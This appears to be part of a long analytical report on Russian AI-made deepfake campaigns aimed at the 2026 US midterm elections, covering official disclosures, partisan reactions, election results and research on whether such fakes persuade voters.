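Unlike the indirect disclosure, the joint statements that ODNI, the FBI and CISA issued in 2024 each identified a fake video that anyone could look up, and named the agencies behind the judgement. If an American prankster had later confessed to making the video of the supposed Haitian voter in Georgia, the agencies would have been visibly wrong. Officials also took a middle course in 2024. *Foreign election meddling extends to Congressional races* (Klepper, 2024) reports that intelligence officials publicly warned that October about Russian, Chinese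 and Cuban operations aimed at races for Congress.

Outsiders had much less information in 2026. Several reporters' quotations from the roundtable match closely, which confirms that Himes and Warner said these things but does not show whether the intelligence was right. Outsiders could not tell which agencies had agreed with the conclusion, how confident they were, or whether any had dissented, as the NSA partly did in 2017. When a spokesperson for Rick Crawford, the Republican chairman of the House committee, accused the two Democrats of quoting the report selectively, readers could not judge who was right.

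Signed statements also have limits, since readers had to take the 2024 attributions largely on trust. Graphika's published analysis of the accounts is more useful than either kind of disclosure for someone who wants to check the reasoning. The 2024 statements about individual videos also gave no overall picture, while the leaks and the roundtable did, including the comparison with earlier years and the absence of an attack on voting systems.

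An official statement is more useful for stopping a false story than for proving who wrote it. Jessica Brandt, a former director of ODNI's Foreign Malign Influence Center, discussed the Talarico video on 2 November in the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. She credited Graphika and other independent researchers with attributing the video. NewsGuard had found that almost 24 hours after the video appeared, Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot were still repeating the accusation when users asked about it. Google's AI Overview was also repeating it, with citations that did not mention the subject. Brandt thinks chatbots are especially likely to do this early on, "when there is no authoritative rebuttal".

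A federal statement could have filled that gap, though perhaps not in time. If the agencies had responded as quickly as they did to the Georgia video, it would have come out around the time NewsGuard was getting the false answers. It would have helped people who asked the chatbots later in the week.

After the roundtable, an ODNI spokesperson told CBS News that Clayton was available to the committees' leaders "24/7 on any issue", and a CIA spokesperson said that Ratcliffe would "continue to be available as appropriate". Neither spokesperson addressed Russia, and neither confirmed or disputed what Warner and Himes had said about the report. Crawford arranged another classified briefing for the House committee in the last week of October, and Warner wanted one for the Senate. ODNI, the FBI and CISA do not appear to have issued a joint statement about the Russian videos before the vote.

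The law requires the agencies to release a public version of their post-election assessment by 2 January 2027. Clayton could name Matryoshka in it, or describe Russia's campaign in general terms and leave out the celebrity videos.

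## Reactions in Washington and Moscow

Republicans mostly responded to the disclosures by attacking the people who made or reported them. A spokesperson for Rick Crawford, the Republican chairman of the House Intelligence Committee, accused Warner and Himes of misusing a classified report. The conservative columnist Daniel Greenfield accused the Democrats of reviving the dispute over Russia and the 2016 election, and doubted that the videos came from Russia. But neither he nor the spokesperson is reported to have denied that Russia was trying to influence the midterms. The White House did not comment when Reuters asked, and the Kremlin said little.

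### The dispute with Rick Crawford

Crawford's office responded in a statement to Politico on the day of the roundtable. According to the Ukrainian site Vlasti.net, a spokesperson called the disclosure a gross breach of trust at best and an obvious attempt to deceive the American people at worst. The spokesperson also complained that Democrats were eager to discuss Russia's activity but hardly mentioned China's.

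The complaint about selective disclosure is serious. Warner and Himes chose which conclusions of a secret document to reveal, 13 days before an election in which their party stood to benefit. A Republican who had read the report and thought their account was misleading could not have corrected it without revealing more classified material.

In the Democrats' defence, they revealed very little. They would not describe the false stories or say which candidates the report named, and much of what they did say had appeared in The New York Times a month earlier. The spokesperson accused them of both saying too much and leaving things out. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, could have dealt with both complaints by releasing an unclassified summary.

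The complaint about China is only partly fair, because both men mentioned China. Landay quotes Himes as saying there was "no reason to believe" that China had stopped its "extremely targeted" efforts to influence voters, and DiMolfetta's summary of the roundtable mentions China alongside Russia. But both men emphasized Russia much more, and justified this by the scale of its efforts, which outsiders could not check.

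Republicans had a particular reason to care about China. In a televised address on 16 July, Trump announced that he was declassifying intelligence that he said supported his claims of Chinese interference in the 2020 election. *Meet the ex-FBI official behind Trump's 'shadow government' remark* (Deese 2026) describes one episode behind the speech, in which Nikki Floris, an FBI official who worked on election security, wrote that she was running a "shadow government" around the time the bureau recalled a report on China. To someone who believes that officials hid intelligence about China in 2020, two Democrats playing down China in 2026 would look like a continuation of that effort.

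Warner disputed the president's account in July. *Trump's 'deep state' speech draws pushback from Warner over Ratcliffe role* (Parks, 2026) reports that his objection concerned John Ratcliffe, now the CIA director. Ratcliffe was Trump's own Director of National Intelligence during the 2020 election, which makes it harder to blame Trump's opponents for how that intelligence was handled.

According to Internetua, Himes said that Crawford had already arranged a committee briefing on election threats the week before the roundtable, in addition to the one due the following week. So the quarrel was mainly about what to tell the public, and much less about whether Congress should examine the threat.

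### A second "Russiagate"?

Greenfield opened his 12 September column, "Dems Try to Reboot Russiagate", with the words "Not this. Not again." Trump's supporters use "Russiagate" for the years of investigation into whether his 2016 campaign worked with Moscow. The column appeared six days before The New York Times reported that US intelligence agencies had found a Kremlin campaign, so Greenfield was responding to MS NOW's story about the celebrity videos, not to any official finding.

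The comparison was persuasive because Trump was reopening the earlier dispute. Raw Story's *'I'm shocked'* (2026) reported on 31 August that he had ordered the release of FBI files to show that the Russia investigation was a hoax. In one file, Trump asks a counterintelligence agent who is briefing him during the 2016 campaign, "Are the Russians bad?"

The argument is best read as a warning that a finding about Russia can become an accusation against Republicans. There was a precedent in 2020, when the Senate Intelligence Committee confirmed that Russia had interfered in the 2016 election. Its report deliberately reached no final conclusion on whether Trump's campaign had coordinated with Moscow, which left the findings "open to partisan interpretation", according to PBS News' *Senate panel finds Russia interfered in the 2016 U.S. election* (2020). Each party could then treat the report as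 support for what it already believed.

Some commentary in 2026 invited the same confusion. The summary of *Russia Launches Disinformation Campaign Against Talarico* (Shalev, 2026) mentions the Russian deepfake in the same sentence as Elon Musk's $158 million gift to a Republican Senate fund, which passed the money to a group attacking Talarico. The article adds that "Musk's money arrived first." No public evidence suggests that the two events were connected, though a reader could easily infer that they were. *Putin Revives His War on American Elections* (Corn, 2026) similarly moves from a report that a Russian oligarch had paid for Donald Trump Jr.'s wedding celebration to the question of whether Putin's operatives were preparing for the midterms.

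Warner and Himes were more careful, and neither accused Trump or his party of working with Russia in the roundtable remarks reported by Reuters and The Record.

Democrats had already answered the "hoax" argument in July 2025, when Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, attacked the intelligence on the 2016 election. Senator Mark Warner said in *Statement of Senate Intel Vice Chair Warner on DNI Gabbard's Sham Claims* (2025) that every Democrat and Republican on the Senate Intelligence Committee had backed its conclusion about Russia. The committee had found that the Russian government used social media for "an information warfare campaign" to benefit Trump. House Intelligence Committee Democrats' *Memo on DNI and HPSCI report* called foreign efforts to influence American democracy unacceptable "regardless of which party" they help or hurt.

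Corn answered people who dismissed such operations with two examples from 2024. The first was a Matryoshka video of a nonexistent Times Square billboard on which Kamala Harris supposedly promised free gender reassignment surgery for children. It had more than 100,000 views on X within four hours, though Bloomberg's later findings about the network's bots suggest that number may be inflated. The second, stronger example is the false abuse accusation against Tim Walz. Jack Posobiec, an activist then working for the Trump campaign, and the influencer Candace Owens helped spread it. Corn thinks millions of voters saw the accusation, though he accepts that there is "no way to tell" whether it made a difference.

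Corn agreed with Greenfield that the celebrity videos had not gone viral. The history of the 2016 investigation is irrelevant to who posted the 2026 videos.

### The administration

The White House and ODNI had not responded to Reuters' questions about the roundtable on 21 October by the time Reuters published its story that afternoon, Landay reported. ODNI later spoke to CBS News about Clayton's availability to Congress, but not about Russia. Trump does not appear to have commented publicly on the celebrity videos before the vote.

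He had, though, acknowledged in general terms that Russia was a threat. His July address named Russia, China, Iran and North Korea as dangers to the American electoral system, according to Sputnik's *Russia Rejects Accusations of Interference in Electoral Processes in US* (2026). On 31 August he also extended the national emergency over foreign interference in elections. The administration did not deny that Russia might interfere, but it declined to discuss what Russia was doing that autumn, even though it had been willing to publish intelligence on China.

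The president's policy towards Moscow is one possible reason. An official announcement that the Kremlin had authorised a campaign against the midterms would have made his recent easing of sanctions on Russia harder to defend. It would also have drawn attention to Executive Order 13848, which requires sanctions after an election if the government finds foreign interference.

The silence could also have more ordinary explanations. Agencies rarely comment on classified reports, and officials may have thought a statement would give obscure videos more publicity. The silence is therefore weak evidence that the White House was protecting Moscow, but it meant that voters heard about the intelligence only from anonymous officials and two members of the opposition.

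### Moscow

Reuters also asked the Russian embassy for comment on 21 October. Neither it nor the Chinese embassy responded immediately. Both governments have previously denied interfering in American elections.

The Kremlin issued its firmest denial of 2026 on 17 July, the day after Trump's address and before the celebrity videos existed. Putin's spokesman Dmitry Peskov told reporters that Russia "had no influence on the United States elections in any way". He said Moscow rejected any such accusation, never interfered in other countries' affairs and expected the same in return. He was replying to Trump, not to researchers or Democrats, and could not have been referring to Matryoshka's American clips.

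On 2 November, the day before the vote, Peskov called the midterms an internal matter for the United States and said that Moscow, like the rest of the world, was watching them very closely. The Russian state broadcaster RT reported the remark without mentioning any accusation of Russian involvement. According to Corn, one of RT's own social media accounts had promoted a deepfake in 2024 in which Harris appeared to joke about the attempts to assassinate Trump.

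Russia could have argued that nobody had publicly identified the people who run Matryoshka, that the US government had published none of its evidence, or that a contractor may serve the Kremlin's interests without an order for each video. Peskov's reported remarks include none of these arguments. Outsiders can learn almost nothing from a blanket denial, because the Kremlin would probably issue one whether or not it had approved the campaign. His denial also covers past elections, so it contradicts findings that US agencies reached with high confidence under presidents of both parties.

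### Preparing for a disputed result

Warner and Himes were more worried about what Trump might do with a claim of foreign meddling than about the fake videos. Himes said they were assuming that "all the stops will be pulled out". According to Matishak, the two men had rehearsed a range of scenarios. In one, the president seized on an isolated, possibly fabricated piece of intelligence. In another, someone blocked the new Congress from taking its seats in January.

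This was why they wanted to be able to reach Clayton and Ratcliffe on election day. The plan relied on two of Trump's appointees answering the phone and contradicting him, at least in private.

The Democrats had been building up to this since January, when the FBI searched an election office in Fulton County, Georgia, with Gabbard present. Warner and Himes wrote to her to demand immediate briefings for their committees. Their letter, which Warner's office released in *Top Intelligence Committee Democrats Demand Answers on Gabbard’s Presence in Fulton County* (2026), also accused her of trying to dismantle the parts of the intelligence agencies that counter foreign threats to elections.

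In their letter of 2 July, House Intelligence Committee Democrats cited an NBC News report about a White House task force that aimed to use declassified intelligence to support Trump's claims about elections. Trump did much the same in his address two weeks later. The Democrats therefore had more evidence for their fear than his refusal to accept defeat in 2020. Matishak lists further reasons for it, including that Trump had sent federal agents to search state voter rolls.

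Republicans could fairly object that the Democrats were accusing the president of something he had not done. Telling voters two weeks in advance that he might fabricate intelligence could also lower trust in the election, which is one of Russia's aims. RT reported on 2 November that Trump planned to make active use of his veto if the Democrats won a majority in either chamber. This was some sign that he expected to accept a defeat, although he could have been planning vetoes while also preparing to contest individual races.

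### Candidates and their own deepfakes

Talarico's campaign responded most visibly, after the Storm-1516 video accused him of abusing a pupil. The former pupil denied the accusation, and according to Shalev, the San Antonio police had no report of any such assault. The other Democrats whom Matryoshka targeted in September seem to have said little publicly about its clips. This was probably sensible, because a statement from a Senate candidate would have reached far more people than most of the videos had.

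Talarico was already the target of domestic fakes. The Advocate's *Ken Paxton’s new anti-trans attack on James Talarico is literally fake* (2026) reported on 10 September that Paxton, his Republican opponent, had released an AI-made video of him delivering an invented sermon about LGBTQ rights. By coincidence, Graphika's earliest examples of the Russian videos date from the same day. Talarico responded to Paxton's videos in a clip that Raw America (2026) posted on 2 October, saying that he did not need AI himself because the truth about his opponent was "bad enough".

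In Georgia, a Republican rival's campaign also used a deepfake of Senator Jon Ossoff in an advertisement. CBS News' *Georgia Rep. Mike Collins' campaign uses AI-generated deepfake of Senator Jon Ossoff* describes the fake Ossoff mocking farmers and defending a government shutdown.

When Warner mentioned fake AI advertisements about Talarico and Ossoff at the roundtable, it is unclear whether he meant the Russian videos, the Republican advertisements or both. Republican campaigns had made fake advertisements about both men, and the word "advertisements" describes those better than it describes Matryoshka's clips. His remark is therefore weak evidence about Russia.

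The domestic deepfakes also made a united response harder. A Republican who condemned the Russian videos simply for faking a Democrat's words would have been condemning Paxton and Collins as well. The Russian operators, however, hid who they were, so voters could not hold them responsible as they can a candidate who runs an advertisement.

### Election officials, news outlets and Congress

State election officials had been much more outspoken in 2024. When the fake video of a Haitian voter appeared, Gabriel Sterling, a senior election official in Georgia, said that "no responsible person" would share such an obvious lie, the Sun Journal reported. No state official appears to have responded as prominently to the fake celebrities in 2026. They had less cause to, since most of the 2026 fakes attacked candidates, while the Georgia video claimed that people were voting illegally in the state.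 Election officials' expertise is in voting, so they could not say with authority whether a celebrity such as Julia Roberts had turned against the Democrats.

The New York Times, one of the news organisations that Matryoshka imitated, covered the fakes, including the Jamie Lee Curtis video that carried the paper's branding. CNN, whose logo was on the first 16 clips, does not seem to have made a widely reported statement about them. In 2025, E! News publicly disowned the fake video report about Ben Stiller and USAID. Such a denial gives fact-checkers something to quote, but Musk had already shared the video by the time E! News issued it.

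The videos do not appear to have led to any bill in Congress before the election. Formal demands for information about foreign threats mostly came before the videos. On 20 July, for example, members wrote to the Justice Department and CISA about Russia's methods in Moldova and Armenia. The letter, published by Representative Ross's office (2026), listed deepfakes, paid protests and an estimated €100 million in cryptocurrencies among the tools Russia had used in Moldova. The tools it listed for Armenia included fabricated news videos, which Matryoshka was posting about the American midterms less than two months later.

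## The final days, the vote and the evidence of effect

At least six of the nine Democratic Senate candidates whom Matryoshka attacked in September won their races. Storm-1516 had also made videos about two of the winners, James Talarico in Texas and Sherrod Brown in Ohio. As of early December, nobody appears to have published a measurement of the fakes' effect on the vote. Studies of earlier Russian campaigns and of political deepfakes suggest that a short clip seen once changes very few votes, but researchers know much less about its effect on turnout.

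### The last ten days

On 23 October researchers told NPR they expected more fakes, with those released around election day focusing on voting and ballot processing. In 2024 Storm-1516 released its ballot-tearing video and its video of the supposed Haitian voter in the last two weeks of the campaign. On election day that year the FBI disowned a fabricated news clip in which it supposedly advised Americans to "vote remotely" because of a terrorist threat at polling stations. Matryoshka used a similar threat against German voters three months later.

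The best-documented fake from the last ten days of the 2026 campaign was a false newscast about a candidate, Brown. The Associated Press reported on it on 28 October. A late release gives fact-checkers less time, but it also leaves fewer voters to influence. Ohioans had been voting early since at least 9 October, so some people who saw the newscast had probably already voted.

Two Russian fakes about ballots or vote counting attracted wide notice in 2024, but none seems to have done so in 2026. The operators may not have made any, the ones they made may have found no audience, or researchers may have found such clips and not yet published them. Bloomberg counted about 130 Matryoshka fakes up to 9 October, and the network probably kept posting after that.

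Federal agencies were much quieter than in 2024. Tuquero (2024) wrote in *Russian influence operations intensified ahead of Election Day* that the government had "responded swiftly" to that year's false videos. In 2026, CISA, which had publicly identified some of the earlier fakes, did not answer when the Associated Press asked about the Brown and Talarico videos, according to MPR News.

### Results in the targeted races

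Democrats won control of the Senate on election night with a net gain of four seats, according to Scripps News' *Democrats win control of U.S. Senate, reclaiming majority from Republicans* (2026). They gained seats in North Carolina, Ohio, Texas and South Carolina. Matryoshka had targeted Roy Cooper, Brown and Talarico, who won the first three.

Brown led the Republican senator Jon Husted by 48.5% to 46.6% with 88% of the vote counted, according to Stevenson (2026), in *Sherrod Brown Beats Jon Husted, boosting Democrats' Senate chances*. Trump had carried Ohio by 11.2 points in 2024. Talarico had 60% of the vote in Texas, according to Radcliffe (2026), in *James Talarico beats Ken Paxton in Texas Democratic breakthrough*, but that was a partial count, and the final margin may differ a good deal.

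Stevenson also lists Georgia and New Hampshire as Democratic gains. Jon Ossoff and Chris Pappas did win there, but their party already held both seats. The Democrats started with 47 seats and reached 54 with seven gains, so they lost none of their own. Abdul El-Sayed must therefore have won in Michigan, and the party must have kept the seats of Cory Booker and John Hickenlooper, whom Matryoshka attacked in October.

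The other three targets, Mary Peltola in Alaska, Troy Jackson in Maine and Joshua Turek in Iowa, were running for Republican seats that were not among the first four gains. Democrats gained three more seats as counting continued. The Cook Political Report, which rates races, had listed Alaska, Iowa, Kansas and Maine among the close contests, according to News From The States' *Democrats score control of US Senate in stunning midterm victory* (2026). If the three later gains came from those four states, at least two of these three targets also won.

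### Why the results do not measure the effect

A win shows only that the fakes did not defeat that candidate, who might have won by more without them. A loss would have been just as hard to interpret, because most losing candidates lose for reasons unconnected with Russia.

Comparing targeted races with the others doesn't show whether the videos had an effect, because the operators chose seats that were already competitive. The two groups therefore differed before the first video appeared. Democrats gained a seat in South Carolina, for example, which was not on Matryoshka's list, but that isn't evidence that being left off the list helped them.

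Larger factors also affected every race. David Niven, a political scientist at the University of Cincinnati, told Newsweek before the vote that in Ohio "the biggest factor right now is that Trump's popularity has plummeted". PBS News' *Democrats take control of the Senate after winning key midterm races* (2026) also attributes the national result to frustration with the president. In Texas, some moderate Republicans were uneasy about Ken Paxton's scandals, Radcliffe reported, and Talarico drew on his Christian faith to reach voters his party usually loses. The two parties' Senate campaigns there were also the most expensive in the country, according to Cobler's *Talarico flips Texas Senate seat in historic Democratic breakthrough* (2026).

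Texans had also seen other deepfakes of Talarico. In March the Senate Republicans' campaign arm released an advertisement in which an AI-generated Talarico recited social media posts he had written years before. The words "AI-generated" appeared in small type in a corner, according to Reuters' *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns* (2026). A survey that found Texans had become more suspicious of Talarico could not easily separate the effect of the Russian video from that of the Republican ones.

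Matryoshka could have changed some votes without anyone noticing. As a rough calculation, suppose that each of Bloomberg's 130 fakes reached 4,000 different Americans, in line with Mother Jones's estimate for one post. The total audience would be 520,000 people, including about 18,000 in Ohio if it was spread evenly across the country. If one in a hundred of those Ohioans switched from Brown to Husted, Brown's lead would shrink by about 360 votes. That is less than 0.01 percentage points if 4 million people voted, roughly the turnout in Ohio's 2022 Senate race.

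These assumptions mostly overstate the operators' reach, since many viewers would have seen several clips and some would not have been American. But the calculation leaves out Storm-1516, which had a much larger audience. Meduza, citing NBC News, reported that one post with the Talarico accusation had passed 1.3 million views by 23 October. Nobody has established how many of those views came from Texas voters.

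### Assessments after the vote

As of early December, ODNI does not appear to have published a post-election assessment of foreign influence. The assessment is due by 18 December, and a public version by 2 January 2027.

The public version may come late. ODNI released its assessment of the 2022 midterms in December 2023, more than a year after the vote. Like the assessments of the 2016 and 2020 elections, the new one will probably not estimate how many votes the operations changed.

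Neither X nor Bluesky seems to have published a post-election review of the Russian fakes. Private researchers have described how the fakes spread, but to measure their effect, they would need to know who saw a video, whether that person later voted, and what similar people who had not seen it did.

### Persuasion

The nearest thing to such a study is *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter in the 2016 US election* (Eady, Paskhalis, Zilinsky and colleagues, 2023), which surveyed nearly 1,500 American Twitter users during the campaign and linked their answers to the posts in their feeds. One percent of the users accounted for 70% of the exposure to the Russian accounts. The most exposed users tended to be strong Republicans, who were already likely to vote the way Russia wanted. In the last month of the campaign, users had an average of about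 four Russian posts a day in their feeds, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians.

Eady and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between exposure to covert Russian posts and changes in attitudes, polarisation or voting. They could have missed a small effect, and they did not study Facebook or the Democratic emails that Russian military intelligence stole. As in the 2026 campaign, people came across the posts among everything else in their feeds. But the posts were not deepfakes, and the most exposed users saw a great many of them over several months.

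Experiments can isolate the effect of a single video. For *Do (Microtargeted) Deepfakes Have Real Effects on Political Attitudes?* (2021), Dobber, Metoui, Trilling and colleagues made a short deepfake in which a Dutch Christian Democrat appeared to joke about the crucifixion, and tested it in an experiment with 278 people. Those who saw it thought less of the politician than a control group did, but on average not of his party.

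This is close to a short clip seen once, which gives the operators some reason for hope. But the participants watched because researchers had asked them to, and they answered questions straight afterwards. On X, a user might scroll past the same clip in two seconds, then see dozens of other posts about the candidate before voting. The finding about the party is also relevant to the celebrity videos, which depended on turning viewers against the Democratic Party as a whole.

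Deepfakes may not be much more convincing than false stories in text or audio. For *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media and (Sometimes) Real Media*, Barari, Lucas and Munger (2025) made deepfakes of a politician with an actor's help and tested them in an experiment with more than 5,000 Americans. The videos deceived up to about half of viewers, and text and audio versions of the same stories deceived people about as often. If that holds for the 2026 fakes, AI mainly helped the operators by making production cheap.

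Debunking a deepfake may not remove its influence. In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) showed people a fake video of someone confessing to wrongdoing. Many participants still relied on the confession when judging the person's guilt, even after reading and believing a warning that the video was fake. The experiment resembles the Talarico accusation more than the celebrity clips because both involve personal misconduct. But the participants had no party loyalty to the person in the video and knew nothing else about them, whereas Texans had been hearing about Talarico for a year.

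A much longer experiment produced a much smaller effect. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) studied 3,160 people who used a chatbot. Whenever a certain economic policy came up, the chatbot covertly argued against the user's view of it. Over eight weeks, this moved opinion by the equivalent of one percentage point, compared with 21 points for a single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly.

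The experiment differs from the Russian campaign in almost every detail. Unlike a video, a chatbot can answer objections, and opinions about a policy may be easier to change than a vote for a party. Both differences should have made the chatbot more persuasive than a clip, so the one-point result suggests that brief, covert messages are unlikely to shift many votes. The result for open persuasion shows that AI can change minds when people are paying attention to an argument, but few people pay that kind of attention to a fake celebrity in their feed.

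The timing was also bad for the operators. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2018) combined 49 field experiments on canvassing, mail and other campaign contact. Its best estimate of the average effect on Americans' choice of candidate in a general election was zero. Campaigns sometimes persuaded people early, but the effect usually faded before election day. Anonymous clips were unlikely to do better in September and October than campaigns with money, local knowledge and volunteers.

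Reuters, however, reported in March that strategists and experts considered the Republican deepfake advertisements effective. It also cited a 2025 study in the Journal of Creative Communications, which found that deepfakes affect people's opinions. That finding is compatible with a small, short-lived effect, and strategists have a commercial interest in believing that advertisements work. A party can also pay to show an advertisement to the same voters repeatedly, so its advertisements are a poor guide to the effect of an obscure clip on X.

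### Turnout

Lisa Kaplan of Alethea thought the final posts were meant to affect turnout more than opinion, and the celebrity scripts would suit that aim too. In *The Effects of Negative Political Campaigns*, Lau, Sigelman and Rovner (2007) reviewed 111 studies of negative campaigning and found no reliable evidence that attacks reduce turnout overall. They did find slightly lower trust in government and a weaker sense among voters that they could influence politics. However, the studies were mostly about openly partisan attacks, and a message from a trusted supporter of one's own side might work differently. The fake celebrities were meant to pass as such supporters, and none of the experiments above tested that kind of message.

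The best-known attempt to use voice cloning against turnout in the United States was domestic. In January 2024 a political consultant arranged thousands of automated calls in which an imitation of Joe Biden's voice urged New Hampshire Democrats not to vote in the state's primary. Biden won the primary as a write-in candidate, but his win does not show how many people stayed at home. A call to a known voter two days before a vote is also far more precisely targeted than a clip on X.

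Researchers could eventually use public records of who voted to compare turnout among people who did and did not see the 2026 videos. They would also need data from X on who saw the videos, and they probably could not detect an effect as small as the one in the Ohio calculation.

### Anger and division

*Assessing the Russian Internet Research Agency's impact on the political attitudes and behaviors of American Twitter users in late 2017* (Bail, Guay, Maloney and colleagues, 2020) followed 1,239 Democrats and Republicans for about a month, looking for signs that Russian accounts had made Americans more hostile to each other. People who had interacted with the accounts did not change substantially on any of six measures, including their feelings about the other party. Most of them were already highly partisan.

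This is fair evidence against lasting polarisation, though only among users who engaged with the accounts. It doesn't rule out a few hours of anger, which might be enough for Kaplan's purpose just before the vote. The false accusation against Talarico was better suited to provoking such anger than an actor's supposed change of mind. Hundreds of people shared copies of it, but it isn't clear from the shares whether they were angry, amused or trying to warn others.

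### Distrust of genuine video

There is better evidence that deepfakes can make people unsure what to believe. In *Deepfakes and Disinformation*, Vaccari and Chadwick (2020) showed 2,005 people in Britain versions of a well-known deepfake in which Barack Obama appears to insult Trump. Some saw a short deceptive extract, in some cases only four seconds long, and others saw the full video, which reveals the trick. The deceptive versions left about twice as many people uncertain as deceived. Those who felt uncertain also trusted news on social media less. The four-second extract closely matches a short clip seen once, although the study measured reactions immediately.

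Less trust in social media might even be a sensible response to a platform full of fakes. The greater danger is that people will stop believing real recordings, which would help politicians deny things they did say. *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2025), named after this benefit, reports five experiments in which more than 15,000 Americans read or watched reports of real political scandals and then saw the politician dismiss the story as false. The denial won back some support when the scandal was reported in text, but largely failed when people had seen video of it.

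That was somewhat reassuring, though the experiments took place when convincing fakes were less common than in 2026. Talarico's campaign was telling the truth when it blamed "AI deepfakes", but a dishonest candidate could say the same about a genuine recording. No study has yet shown that the Russian videos made this defence more believable. Speaking about the growing use of political deepfakes in general, including those made by American campaigns, Daniel Schiff, a Purdue University professor and one of the paper's three authors, told Reuters that the harm to the credibility of elections "very much risks being supercharged".

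### Newsroom time and the people in the videos

Any effect on votes remains hypothetical, but the campaign did create work for journalists. Lead Stories had to search for the recordings behind the celebrity videos and track down Talarico's former pupil, and the Associated Press did similar work on the Brown newscast. Nobody has added up the hours, some of which newsrooms might otherwise have spent on other false stories.

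The election result also did not undo the harm to private individuals. Haya Akbik had interned for Brown several years earlier and was not a candidate when the newscast attributed invented claims to her. "It's my name, it's my reputation," she told the Associated Press, and she called on Congress to regulate such videos. After Brown won, copies of the video still carried Akbik's name and picture.
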